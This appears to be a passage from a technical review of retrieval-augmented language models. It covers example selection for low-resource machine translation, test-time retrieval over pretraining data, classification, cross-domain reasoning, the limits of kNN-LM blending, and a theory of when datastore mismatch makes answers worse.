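Moerman and colleagues ran the main comparison with TranslateGemma-27b, an open model built for translation, and 15 examples per prompt. Its average ChrF score was 55.77 without examples. Random examples raised it by 3.34 points and fuzzy matches by 6.29. A little over half of the gain from fuzzy matches therefore came from having any examples from the same source, and the rest from choosing similar ones. The first five fuzzy matches provided most of the improvement, and the score peaked at 12 examples.

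The gains were largest for Pashto, Somali and Tigrinya, the three languages with the least training data. Fuzzy matches added an average of 11.07 points for these languages and beat random examples by 5.60 points. Tigrinya's score rose from 14.04 to 29.99. For the eight languages with the most data, fuzzy matches beat random examples by only 2.06 points, and in Spanish random examples did slightly better.

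The results are less favourable on COMET. The average was 88.25 without examples, 88.95 with random ones and 89.21 with fuzzy matches, so choosing similar examples over random ones added only about a quarter of a point. Fuzzy matches lowered the score for Albanian from 90.32 to 86.23 and for Romanian from 91.45 to 89.28, although ChrF rose for both. COMET also peaked earlier, at five examples, and was slightly lower with 20 than with none. Moerman and colleagues describe the COMET pattern as similar to that of ChrF, but the best number of examples differs between the two scores, and in some languages examples raise one score and lower the other. They consider COMET unreliable for some languages, but not for Albanian or Romanian. One possible explanation is that the examples brought the wording closer to the reference in most sentences but caused serious errors in a few.

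Moerman and colleagues then compared ModernMT, which the project already used, with two language models, each given 15 fuzzy matches in the prompt. The table shows average ChrF scores, with the two most unusual languages listed separately.

| Languages | ModernMT | ModernMT with memory | TranslateGemma-27b | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 63.42 | 66.60 | 62.06 | 65.38 |
| Eight with the most data | 65.03 | 68.62 | 66.98 | 67.91 |
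| Armenian, Albanian, Georgian | 72.59 | 74.72 | 63.82 | 69.72 |
| Pashto, Somali, Tigrinya | 49.97 | 53.10 | 47.19 | 54.29 |
| Georgian only | 83.74 | 79.87 | 61.70 | 65.69 |
| Tigrinya only | 29.48 | 34.29 | 29.99 | 43.00 |

The memory improved ModernMT in 13 of the 14 languages, so retrieved sentences helped whether the system used them to adapt its weights or placed them in a prompt. ModernMT with its memory had the highest average, 1.22 points ahead of Gemini. Excluding Georgian reduces this lead to 0.2 points, but also excluding Tigrinya, where Gemini was far ahead, raises it to about 1.0.

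The Georgian result is odd because Georgian is the only language in which the memory made ModernMT worse, yet ModernMT's ChrF score of 83.74 is the highest of any system in any language. Moerman and colleagues suggest that Georgian's small alphabet and regular word structure raise ChrF scores, but those features should have helped the language models too, and the models scored about 18 to 22 points lower. On COMET, TranslateGemma scored slightly higher than ModernMT in Georgian. ModernMT's high ChrF score may only mean that its wording was close to the human translator's.

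In Tigrinya, Gemini scored 8.70 points higher than ModernMT with its memory. Moerman and colleagues report no score for Gemini without examples, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the fuzzy matches and how much from Gemini's own knowledge of Tigrinya. Gemini's translations may still be too poor for residents to use. Bilingual experts reached that conclusion about ModernMT's Tigrinya translations in an earlier evaluation for the same project, and no one has yet repeated the evaluation with Gemini's.

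Privacy also affects the choice of system, because messages about medical appointments are sensitive and both Gemini and ModernMT run on a company's servers. An asylum centre could run TranslateGemma on its own computers, but that model's average was 3.3 points below Gemini's and 4.5 below that of ModernMT with a memory.

### Similar examples or more of them?

Models can now take in hundreds of examples, which could make careful selection unnecessary. Setiawan, Merx and Lau (2026) argue in *Context Volume Drives Performance* that the number of examples matters more than the method used to find them. They studied Dhao, an Indonesian language with fewer than 5,000 speakers. The New Testament is almost the only text available in both English and Dhao, and they tested translation on the first 500 verses of Genesis.

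A translation model fine-tuned on the New Testament scored 36.17 chrF++ on held-out verses from it, but only 27.11 on Genesis. Setiawan and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash correct the model's drafts, with similar sentences from the New Testament and a grammar book in the prompt. The corrections fixed some serious errors. One draft translated "the Lord came down" as King David coming down, presumably because David is a frequent name in the New Testament. Other drafts repeated the same words endlessly.

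The table shows chrF++ scores for three ways of selecting examples. The third selects them by overlapping character sequences, avoiding sequences that earlier picks already cover.

| Number of examples | BM25 | Embeddings | Varied overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31.65 | 31.98 | 32.09 |
| 20 | 33.31 | 33.50 | 33.74 |
| 60 | 33.97 | 34.72 | 34.98 |
| 100 | 34.19 | 34.87 | 34.93 |

The best chrF++ score, 35.28, came from searching separately for each word in the sentence, which produced about 137 examples. With about 272 examples, the score fell to 34.22. Adding a dictionary to the best version left chrF++ almost unchanged at 35.21, close to the score on the New Testament. On a stricter measure based on BLEU, the version with the dictionary scored 19.88, well below the 25.19 on the New Testament.

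In this experiment, the choice among reasonable retrievers makes little difference. At any given number of examples, the three retrievers differ by a point or less, while going from 5 examples to 60 adds between two and three points. All three look for similar sentences, so their close scores don't show that similarity is unimportant. The only random control used the same five examples for every verse and scored 29.62. Five similar examples scored 2.0 to 2.5 points higher, a gain about as large as that from going from 5 examples to 60.

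*An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (Lu, Jhajj and colleagues, 2026) compares similar examples, retrieved with BM25, with a control of randomly selected ones. It tests translation from English into ten languages with little training data, including Efik, Ladin and Tamazight. With five examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 36.7 chrF++ using BM25 and 34.4 using random selection. The scores were 40.3 and 37.5 with 50 examples, 41.2 and 40.2 with 250, and 41.8 and 41.7 with 1,000. Fifty similar examples therefore worked about as well as 250 random ones, at a much lower cost per translation. The gap nearly disappeared at 1,000 because the whole collection held only 1,012 sentences, so both methods selected almost all of it. A larger datastore might preserve some of the advantage.

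The source of the examples mattered too. The original examples came from the same kind of text as the test. For seven of the languages, Lu and colleagues replaced them with Bible verses, also selected with BM25. The verses helped less in all seven, and adding more of them either did not improve the translations further or made them worse.

They also compared retrieval with fine-tuning on the same 1,012 sentences. For Efik, a Nigerian language, the open model Gemma 3 scored 19.8 with neither. Fine-tuning on the full set raised the score to 27.3, while putting 25 retrieved examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, raised it to 28.4. Combining fine-tuning with 250 retrieved examples raised it to 30.1. Retrieval therefore still helped after the model had trained on the same sentences it retrieved, just as GPT-Neo and LLaMA had gained from text in their own training data.

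The most similar sentences are not always the best ones to retrieve, however. In *G2C-MT*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2026) translated technical documents one sentence at a time, with four earlier sentences from the same document and their translations in the prompt. Choosing the four most similar sentences usually did no better than using the four immediately before. From English to Chinese with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the similar sentences gave a BLEU score of 39.9, about the same as no context (40.0), while the preceding ones gave 44.9. In a manual, each step often depends on the one before it, and a search for similar wording can miss that connection.

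Adding examples also helps only up to a point. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (Salim, Carlin and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts with up to about a million tokens of material for translating to and from Javanese and Sundanese, using two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, both built for long prompts. Most of the gain came within the first 16,000 to 65,000 tokens, and amounted to about 4 points of chrF++ and 5 to 6 points of COMET on a 100-point scale. More material added little, and near the maximum length the scores fell, in some cases below those with no examples. One of the models also began to produce much longer outputs.

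Salim and colleagues used the first rows of each collection or drew rows at random, rather than selecting examples by similarity, and found no significant difference between the two methods. Their results show the limits of adding text indiscriminately, and a good retriever might reach the same quality with far fewer tokens. Larger models may also handle long prompts better. In Lu and colleagues' tests, Gemini was still improving slightly at 1,000 examples, while the smaller Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 sometimes failed at 500 or 1,000.

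## Does it work outside machine translation?

In translation, retrieved sentences mainly show the model how a publisher writes, but for other tasks the model needs different information. It needs a fact to answer a quiz question, while labelling product reviews requires knowing which labels to use and how to write them. For a maths problem, the most useful document may be one that solves a similar problem.

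### Knowledge and mathematics

Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, trained five language models and then let them search their own training collections while answering questions. The collections hold about 1.2 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and mathematical texts. For each question, an encoder finds the 100 closest documents, a reranker orders them by reading each one together with the question, and the best ones go into the prompt. The table shows results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects.

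| Model weights | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 |

The last column estimates how much more training compute each model would need to reach the same score without retrieval. To calculate it, Fang and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores without retrieval:

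accuracy = 0.25 + 0.69 / (1 + exp[−0.80 (log₁₀ C − 22.39)])

C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. The curve starts at 25%, the score from guessing, and levels off at 94%, the estimated best possible score. It reaches 60.6% at 5.3 times the compute of the smallest model. The average multiplier is 4.86, so retrieval improved scores about as much as using five times the training compute.

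The multiplier fell to 2.9 for the largest model, but that figure is the least certain because it extends the curve beyond any model that was trained. A direct comparison supports the general size of the effect. With retrieval, the 36.8-billion-weight model scored higher than the largest model without it, although the largest had used 4.2 times as much compute. None of these figures include the compute needed to search and to read longer prompts for every question.

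Retrieval helped more in science and maths subjects, where the average multiplier was 6.2, than in the humanities, where it was 2.5. This would be surprising if the documents only supplied facts. Fang and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt may also let the model do more processing. Some documents probably showed methods too, since the datastore included collections of maths questions with answers, but it isn't clear from the experiments what the models took from them.

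They then tested Llama 3.1 8B, a public model whose training data probably overlaps with the datastore. They combined retrieval with self-consistency, which means the model answers each question several times and the most common answer is used. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Math-500 contains mathematics problems, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions.

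| Method | MMLU | Math-500 | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 71.6 | 48.7 | 30.6 | 1.5 |
| Self-consistency | 75.3 | 55.9 | 31.4 | – |
| Retrieval with reranking | 77.7 | 56.8 | 34.8 | 74.0 |
| Both | 81.0 | 64.3 | 36.1 | – |
| Both, with more varied documents | 82.1 | 64.4 | 36.8 | – |

The full system gained 10.5 points on MMLU, compared with 3.7 from self-consistency alone and 6.1 from retrieval alone. On Math-500 the two methods helped about equally, and together they added nearly the sum of their separate gains. In the last row, the system used maximal marginal relevance to choose documents less similar to one another and gave each attempt a different random selection of them. Most of the gain on GPQA came from physics, where the score rose from 28.3 to 38.3. The chemistry score rose by only about three points.

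SimpleQA is the clearest case of retrieval supplying facts, and the score depends heavily on what the datastore contains. More than 70% of the answers are in Wikipedia. Llama scored 59.1% with a standard text version of Wikipedia from June 2025, and 69.0% with a version from the same month that kept more of the tables and information boxes. Adding the other web pages that the benchmark lists as sources raised the score to 85.2%.

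A datastore this large may also contain the test questions. Fang and colleagues found 14.1% of MMLU and 32.0% of Math-500 in their datasets. They removed every document that shared 16 consecutive tokens with an MMLU question, or 26 with a Math-500 problem, and repeated the test on the models they had trained. The gain on MMLU hardly changed, while the one on Math-500 shrank but was still substantial. Reworded copies could have passed this filter, so the check doesn't rule out all help from leaked questions. They didn't run this check on SimpleQA, where the whole task is to find a document that contains the answer.

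### Documents the model has already seen

Fang and colleagues also built a datastore from exactly the texts their smallest model had trained on. The model scored 48.7% on MMLU without retrieval, 58.6% with this datastore, and 60.6% when it searched the full set of documents. Retrieving documents it had already trained on therefore produced more than 80% of the gain.

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this more systematically in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They built datastores from the same source, some with documents from a model's training data and others with documents they had held back. For each question, the system put five passages in the prompt. The questions came from nine benchmarks covering science, general knowledge and common sense.

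They divide the gain from unseen documents into the access benefit, which is the improvement that already-seen documents produce, and the novelty premium, which is any further improvement from unseen documents. If unseen documents lowered perplexity by 10 points and already-seen ones by 8, the access benefit would be 80% of the gain and the novelty premium 20%. For models with 728 million to 3 billion weights, the access benefit was 72–92% of the median gain. The novelty premium was largest for models with little training and generally approached zero as training increased. Retrieval in these tests mostly gave the model easier access to material it had trained on but could not reliably recall.

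These percentages describe the perplexity of the correct answer. They don't tell us what share of the additional correct answers came from familiar documents.

Singh and colleagues also fitted a formula for how the gain depends on the model:

gain = C · (N / 10⁹)^−δ · (D / 10N)^−ζ · log(1 + ηR / 10⁹)

N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the datastore. The other symbols are constants fitted for each benchmark. On Natural Questions, δ is 0.60 and ζ is 0.26, so a model ten times larger, with the same amount of training per weight, would gain a quarter as much from retrieval. Ten times more training per weight would reduce the gain to 55% of its original size. Seven of the nine benchmarks followed this pattern. The exceptions were CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, which both test reasoning. A datastore with one token per model weight was typically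 enough for 91% of the largest gain observed, so larger datastores added little.

The pattern reverses for accuracy. On most of the multiple-choice benchmarks, larger and better-trained models gained more correct answers from retrieval, even though their perplexity improved less. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1% and a wrong one 0.4%, and a passage on the topic raises these to 1% and 4%. The right answer is now ten times as probable, but the model still picks the wrong one. A larger model may understand the passage well enough to tell which answer is right.

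This seems to conflict with the MMLU results, where the gain in accuracy shrank from 12 points to under 6 as the models grew. But the smallest of those models had 6.4 billion weights, about twice as many as the largest one Singh and colleagues trained. Small models may be too weak to use the documents well, while the largest ones can already answer more of the questions without them. No single experiment has covered the whole range of sizes, so this explanation is a guess.

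### Classification and tagging

In classification, the retrieved documents show the model what the labels are and where the boundaries between them lie, but they rarely contain the answer. The 30-task retriever study found large gains from such documents, but its datastore held labelled examples from the same tasks.

In *Adapt in Contexts*, Long, Wang and Pan (2023) studied a harder situation, in which a developer has labels for one domain but only unlabelled text from the target domain. One task was to mark names, such as those of genes or companies, in biomedical texts, tweets and financial agreements, using labels from news articles. The other was to judge Amazon reviews of products such as books, using labels from reviews of electronics.

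The method retrieves five similar sentences from the unlabelled domain for each labelled sentence. It then fine-tunes the model to predict both the label and the words of the retrieved sentences, so the model learns the task and the new domain's language together. This adaptation happens during fine-tuning rather than at inference.

For comparison, they gave frozen models labelled examples from the other domain, chosen either at random or by similarity. The table averages results over six tagging datasets and six pairs of domains for sentiment. Tagging scores are F1, which penalises both missed names and false ones, and sentiment scores are the percentage correct.

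| Model | Adaptation | Tagging | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, frozen | No examples | 26.3 | 71.6 |
| ChatGPT, frozen | Random examples | 31.1 | 72.9 |
| ChatGPT, frozen | Similar examples | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| LLaMA-Alpaca, frozen | No examples | 16.6 | 61.5 |
| LLaMA-Alpaca, frozen | Random examples | 21.6 | 55.9 |
| LLaMA-Alpaca, frozen | Similar examples | 24.9 | 64.1 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Labelled text only | 39.8 | 65.7 |
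| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | With retrieved text | 43.3 | 69.5 |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned | Labelled text only | 31.7 | 72.0 |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned | With retrieved text | 32.6 | 74.1 |

With ChatGPT, random examples beat similar ones in all twelve comparisons. Long and colleagues suggest that varied examples give a better idea of the task when none of them come from the right domain. With LLaMA-Alpaca, however, similar examples did better in eleven of the twelve, so the ChatGPT result may reflect the 2023 version of that model more than it reflects retrieval. ChatGPT's gain from random examples fits the earlier finding by Min and colleagues that examples can help by showing the format and the possible labels.

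Fine-tuning was clearly better for tagging. RoBERTa, with 561 million weights, scored an average of 12 points higher than the best ChatGPT setting, although ChatGPT did better on one of the biomedical datasets. The difference was much smaller for sentiment analysis, a task that needs little knowledge of a particular labelling scheme.

Similarity mattered during fine-tuning too. When Long and colleagues replaced the retrieved sentences with random ones from the new domain, LLaMA's sentiment score dropped to 62.4, well below its score with no added text. They also tried the more usual approach of training first on the new domain's text and then on the labelled examples. On book reviews, this scored 74.2, almost the same as training on the labelled examples alone, while their method scored 77.3. These models are very old, and a current one would probably need less help with either task.

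### Reasoning with examples from another domain

Worked solutions take a lot of effort to write, so a developer may have them for one kind of problem but not another. In 2026, two groups that shared several members tested whether a solution from a different field can still show a model how to reason.

In *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) retrieved examples from one dataset and put them in the prompt for questions from another. The datasets were five logic tests and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table shows how much maths examples found by embedding search changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without examples.

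| Test | Gemma 3, 4 billion | Gemma 3, 12 billion | Gemma 3, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA (artificial chains of deductions) | −6.0 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| FOLIO (formal logic in ordinary language) | −1.0 | −2.0 | +2.5 |
| ProofWriter (proofs from given rules) | −6.2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Logical Deduction (logic puzzles) | +0.3 | +2.0 | +8.3 |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission puzzles) | −1.3 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

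The best result for the largest model was a gain of 12.3 points on Logical Deduction, using examples from ProofWriter. The worst result in the study was a 27.6-point drop in accuracy, from 93.0% to 65.4%, when the smallest model answered ProntoQA questions using Logical Deduction examples chosen by BM25. When embedding search chose the examples from the same source, accuracy fell by only 2.4 points, so the choice of retriever can matter a great deal when the examples come from the wrong field.

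Liu and colleagues conclude that a model must reach a certain size before it can reliably use such examples. They attribute the gains to matching structures of reasoning. For instance, a maths solution that goes from price to discount to total has the same chain-like form as a proof in which one fact implies a second, which implies a third. In one case, the model skipped a link in a logical chain until it was given an example with a complete chain.

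The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. The largest model improved on Logical Deduction by 6 to 12 points with every source and retriever, so it may have benefited from seeing any worked solution. The study had no control with random examples. Some of the smaller gains may also be noise. Subtracting the reported gains from the scores shows that the largest model's accuracy on AR-LSAT without examples varied from 34.8% to 40.0% in different parts of the same table. The apparent gain of 6.1 points from FOLIO examples is relative to the lowest of these baselines.

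Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective In-context Cross-domain Knowledge Transfer via Domain-invariant-neurons-based Retrieval*, tried to search for structure directly. Their retriever compares only the neurons in the model's internal vector that are unusually active, or unusually inactive, in both domains. The idea is that these neurons respond to a problem's form rather than its subject. The system then puts the two best-matching examples in the prompt.

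Across nine models, average accuracy rose by 0.4 to 2.0 points compared with no examples. Most of this gain came from using maths problems as examples for FOLIO, which raised accuracy by 2.7 points on average. Using FOLIO examples for maths raised it by only 0.3 points. Yan and colleagues also report that their method outperformed two other retrieval methods, but their tables give those two methods identical scores on every model, which suggests that at least one set of scores is wrong.

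It is also unclear how much the special neurons contribute. On FOLIO, searching with randomly chosen neurons still produced about 40–60% of the gain for three of the four models tested. The published rule for selecting the special neurons would also select nothing with a positive threshold, as printed. It requires a neuron's average activity in each domain to be above the average for both domains combined, or below it in each, but the combined average always lies between the two. The released code may use a different calculation.

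### The limits of nearest-neighbour blending

The gains described so far came from adding documents to the prompt or from fine-tuning. Nearest-neighbour blending has done much worse outside translation, even where it lowers perplexity.

*kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) tested blending on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia. A small GPT-2 was given the first 100 tokens of each passage and generated the next 150. Blending lowered the model's perplexity on the real articles from 14.8 to 12.6, but the text it generated was no better. One automatic measure improved slightly, another stayed the same, and the blended text was less predictable to GPT-3. Three English teachers and editors compared 45 pairs of continuations. They preferred plain GPT-2 in 51% of their judgements and blending in 49%, and all three agreed on only 17 pairs.

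Perplexity can fall even when most predictions get worse. In this experiment, blending raised the probability of the correct token in only 42% of cases. With λ = 0.25, a token can lose at most a quarter of its probability but can gain far more. Suppose that out of ten tokens, six lose a quarter of their probability, three stay the same and one rises from 0.01 to 0.20. Perplexity falls by 12%. But when the model writes its own text, it is less likely to pick the right token in six of those places, and it has only a 20% chance of doing so in the one that improved.

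A second problem is that the system searches with the text the model has written so far, which becomes less like the human-written text in the datastore as it gets longer. In longer passages, the predictions from the retrieved neighbours became more scattered, and they did so faster than the model's own predictions. Translation may be less affected because the source sentence constrains the output and the texts are short.

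*Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) repeated the comparison with newer models of 7 and 8 billion weights. It used one datastore built from Wikipedia, news and reviews, and another built from about 3,900 maths textbooks. Each datastore lowered perplexity on its own kind of text and raised it on the other.

Geng and colleagues conclude that blending helps with tasks that depend on memory, such as judging sentiment or identifying a topic, but the gains are very small. Over nine such tasks, the general datastore raised Llama 2's average from 71.4% to 71.8% and left Llama 3's almost unchanged. On one sentiment test the maths textbooks gave the best result, which they call a coincidence, since even textbooks contain plenty of positive and negative words.

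On reasoning tasks, blending mostly lowered the scores. Llama 2 solved 14.8% of the GSM8K maths problems alone, 13.5% with the textbooks and 12.1% with the general datastore. The losses were usually smaller than this, and a few tests showed slight gains. The mistakes show why the method struggles:

- For the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the model alone answered "Tesco". One of the neighbours was a news story with the phrase "Supermarket giant Asda", and the blended model answered "Asda".
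- One question required an actor who had appeared in both "Stargate SG-1" and "Twin Peaks". The neighbours only suggested people from "Stargate SG-1", and the model chose the wrong one.
- When a question asked for the total of three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, the neighbours were passages in which some number came next. The model answered 10 instead of 11.

In each case, the search found text in which the same kind of word came next. Such text helps with phrasing, but it doesn't show which supermarket is the largest or how many instruments there are.

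Better retrieval would only partly solve this. Geng and colleagues added the test questions and their answers to the datastore, so that the right answer was always among the neighbours. On Natural Questions, perplexity fell from 112.6 to 8.9, but accuracy only rose from 23.6% to 46.4%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, accuracy rose from 25.1% to 49.9%. Part of the reason may be that the neighbours' weight in their main experiments was at most 0.3. If the model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.5, that token keeps at least 0.35 after blending and can still be more probable than the right one. A higher weight would not help with an ordinary datastore, since the best λ they found on HotpotQA and OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, was close to zero.

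*Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) weakens one of the original arguments for blending, that it helps most with rare patterns. It found that blending made GPT-2's predictions of rare tokens worse on Wikipedia text, which GPT-2 had not trained on. Khandelwal and colleagues, who made the original argument, had examined cases in which blending did much better than the model alone. Rare names could be common among those cases even if blending makes predictions of rare tokens worse on average.

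These failures don't apply to retrieval in general, since Llama gained eight points on Math-500 from documents in its prompt. The model reads those documents before it works out an answer, so it can compare them and use them in its reasoning. Blending only changes the probabilities after the model has computed them.

### Code, law and medicine

A retrieved program can supply both a method and the conventions of a particular project. *An Empirical Study of Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) found that retrieval improved three older code models on three datasets. Fang and colleagues tested a more recent model, GPT-4o, on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Its score rose from 37.9% to 42.8% when they gave it three retrieved documents from collections of Python code.

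A few close matches seem to be enough. *Repository-Level Solidity Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains. Retrieved examples worked better than generic ones for every model. Qwen2.5 did best with two examples and CodeLlama with three. Meng (2025), in *When More Retrieval Hurts*, studied code review, where the model comments on a programmer's changes, and got the best results from a single past review. This review made the comments less generic and more focused on the problem.

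None of these results show whether fine-tuning on the same code would work better. In the closest comparison, Bertolissi and colleagues found that a model predicted Python code better with test-time training than with ordinary fine-tuning, but they did not test whether it could write working programs.

There is less evidence on law and medicine. In the MMLU experiments, retrieval raised the 6.4-billion-weight model's score by 17.0 points in international law, 16.6 in college medicine and 21.1 in medical genetics. These subjects are among the ten that gained most, so they are not typical of the exam. Fang and colleagues also compared the smaller model's wrong answers that only retrieval fixed with those that only a model twice the size fixed. Professional law was prominent in both groups, which may just reflect the large number of law questions in MMLU.

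They did not compare retrieval with fine-tuning on legal or medical texts. Wei and colleagues ran a more similar comparison in biology, law and finance, and found that a memory trained on each domain's texts helped more than retrieved documents in the prompt. Multiple-choice exams are also a poor guide to work such as drafting a contract, where house style, which retrieval conveyed in translation, could matter more.

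### What separates the tasks that gain

The largest gains came when a single document contained the answer, or most of its wording, and was similar enough to the question for a search to find it. Questions in SimpleQA and sentences in medicine leaflets are like this. The "Stargate" question is not, because its answer depends on two documents and a search for similar text found only one. Improving the search mostly helps where retrieval already works. When Singh and colleagues searched with queries based on the correct answer, results improved on tasks that depend on knowledge but changed little on the others.

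The model also needs room to improve. The largest Gemma model solved about 93% of the GSM8K problems without examples, and examples from other fields never changed its score by more than about half a point. Current models would already do well on many of the tests in this section, so the published gains probably overstate what retrieval would add to current models. Facts that are obscure or newer than the training data are an exception, because a stronger model may still not know them.

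Training has an advantage when every input depends on the same set of rules. *ORDER* (2026) tested this with action plans for an invented world, whose rules no model could have known in advance. Some small models trained on the rules almost never produced a valid plan, and with retrieval, one of them produced only valid plans. But the best result with retrieval did not exceed the best result from training alone. *ORDER* attributes this to the need to combine several rules, which is harder when the model has only just read them. Fine-tuning also won in tagging, where one labelling scheme applies to every sentence.

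Retrieval does better than fine-tuning when each input needs a different detail, or when there is too little material to train on. In the Efik translation tests, retrieval did slightly better than fine-tuning, and using both was better still. Retrieval also helped all five models in the MMLU experiments, even though they had already trained on the collections being searched.

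## When does retrieval make answers worse?

Examples from the wrong source can make answers worse, as they did in some of the reasoning tests. Zhu and colleagues offer a theory of when this should happen, treating retrieval as a form of domain adaptation, in which a system learns from examples in one domain (the datastore's) and answers questions from another (the user's).

### Two kinds of mismatch

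Suppose a shop's chatbot answers "Can I still return this?" by retrieving similar past questions and the answers staff gave. The stored questions may be mostly about shoes, while today's customers mostly ask about coats. This difference in inputs is called covariate shift. If the same return rule applies to both, the old answers are still right, and the only problem is that fewer stored questions closely match the new ones.

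Now suppose the shop has cut its return period from 30 days to 14. When a customer asks about a return on day 20, the stored answers are "yes", but the right answer is now "no". This change in the right answer for the same input is called posterior drift. Better search does not help, because it retrieves even more examples of customers who asked on day 20 and were told "yes".

### The theorem

Zhu and colleagues compare two ways of filling a prompt with n labelled examples. One picks them at random from the user's own domain. The other retrieves the n nearest from a large datastore, which may come from a different domain. They measure excess error, meaning how much more often the system is wrong than the best possible predictor would be. Leaving out constants, they prove that the excess error is at most

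random examples: n^(−α(β+1)/(2α+1))

retrieved examples: ε + n^(−(β+1)/2)

The three symbols describe the task:

- α is smoothness. It is high if the probability of each answer changes only gradually from one input to similar ones.
- β is high if few inputs are close calls, where "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely.
- ε is the share of the user's inputs for which the stored answers may be unreliable. For the shop, it is the share of customers who ask between day 15 and day 30.

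The proof assumes that the language model gives the most common answer among its examples. When n examples are chosen at random, most are too far from the input to be informative, so it is best to count only about n^(2α/(2α+1)) of them. With α = 1, that means counting 64 of 512 examples. Retrieved examples are all close to the input, so the model can count all 512.

With k votes, the share of "yes" votes typically differs from the true probability by about 1/√k. An error of this size changes the answer only if the true probability is within about 1/√k of one half. As k grows, fewer cases fall within this range, at a rate that depends on β. Each mistake also matters less, because the wrong answer is nearly as likely to be right as the other one. Multiplying the two effects gives the power β + 1 in both formulas.

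Extra votes can't remove ε, because they are votes for the old rule. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the datastore can guarantee an excess error below ε/2. Two shops could have identical archives but opposite current rules for a share ε of questions. The system would give the same answers in both, so averaged across the two shops it would get half of those questions wrong, and in at least one shop it would do that badly or worse. The proof does not cover a system that also receives the current rule, for example in its prompt.

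Covariate shift is much less serious in this theory. It multiplies the error by a constant, but the error still falls towards zero as n grows.

With α = β = 1 and constants ignored, random examples give 0.157 at n = 16, and retrieved ones give 0.063 + ε, so retrieval is better if the mismatch ε is below about 0.095. At n = 256, the values are 0.025 and 0.004 + ε, and ε must be below about 0.021. Users who have more good examples of their own should therefore accept less mismatch in a datastore.

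### Tests on artificial data

Zhu and colleagues tested these predictions on a task in which each input is a single number and the datastore holds 100,000 examples. To create drift, they swapped the probabilities of the two labels for a share ε of the inputs. The table shows the excess error of a nearest-neighbour voter.

| Examples | n = 16 | n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from the user's domain | 0.128 | 0.018 |
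| Retrieved, ε = 0 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| Retrieved, ε = 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| Retrieved, ε = 0.4 | 0.124 | 0.120 |
| Retrieved, ε = 1 | 0.280 | 0.304 |

Retrieval was better until ε reached about 0.4 with 16 examples, or about 0.08 with 512. TabPFN, a transformer trained to predict from examples in its context, behaved much like the voter.

These limits are higher than the ones calculated above, partly because drift raises the error less in this task. Even the best predictor is wrong 35% of the time, so following reversed labels everywhere adds only about 0.31 to the error.

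The theorem also requires a datastore that grows faster than n, roughly as n^(3/2) when α = 1, which is 512 examples for n = 64. With 64 retrieved examples, the voter's error was 0.140 when the datastore held 128 examples and 0.019 when it held 512, compared with 0.079 for random examples. A datastore that is too small can therefore make retrieval worse than random selection even without drift, because many of the "nearest" examples are not near. TabPFN was less sensitive to this, probably because it can give distant examples less weight.

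### Predicting one person's ratings

To test a task on which people disagree, Zhu and colleagues used sentences that several people had each rated from "very negative" to "very positive". The raters disagreed about 40% of the time. Qwen3.5-4B had to predict how a particular person would rate a sentence. The datastores drew on ratings by 1,481 people, and the test covered 878 of them.

The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions with four datastores of increasing mismatch. The first row is the comparison without retrieval.

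| Source of the examples | 4 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings, at random | 53.8 | 34.8 | 11.7 |
| Retrieved from the person's own ratings | 26.3 | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| Retrieved from their own and 100 other people's | 26.5 | 16.2 | 14.2 |
| Retrieved from everyone's | 53.5 | 49.1 | 48.0 |
| Retrieved from everyone else's | 63.3 | 61.5 | 61.9 |

Retrieval from the person's own ratings worked best throughout. Adding ratings from 100 other people made little difference with four examples in the prompt, but with 32 it made retrieval worse than random selection. With everyone's ratings in the datastore, the error stayed near 50% however many examples were used. Zhu and colleagues conclude that pooling all available data is not a safe default, and that a small datastore that fits the user can work better than a large one that doesn't.

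A stronger model, Qwen3.5-27B, did not solve the problem. It made far fewer errors with four examples from the person's own ratings (11.8%), but was still wrong 50.2% of the time with 32 examples from everyone's ratings.

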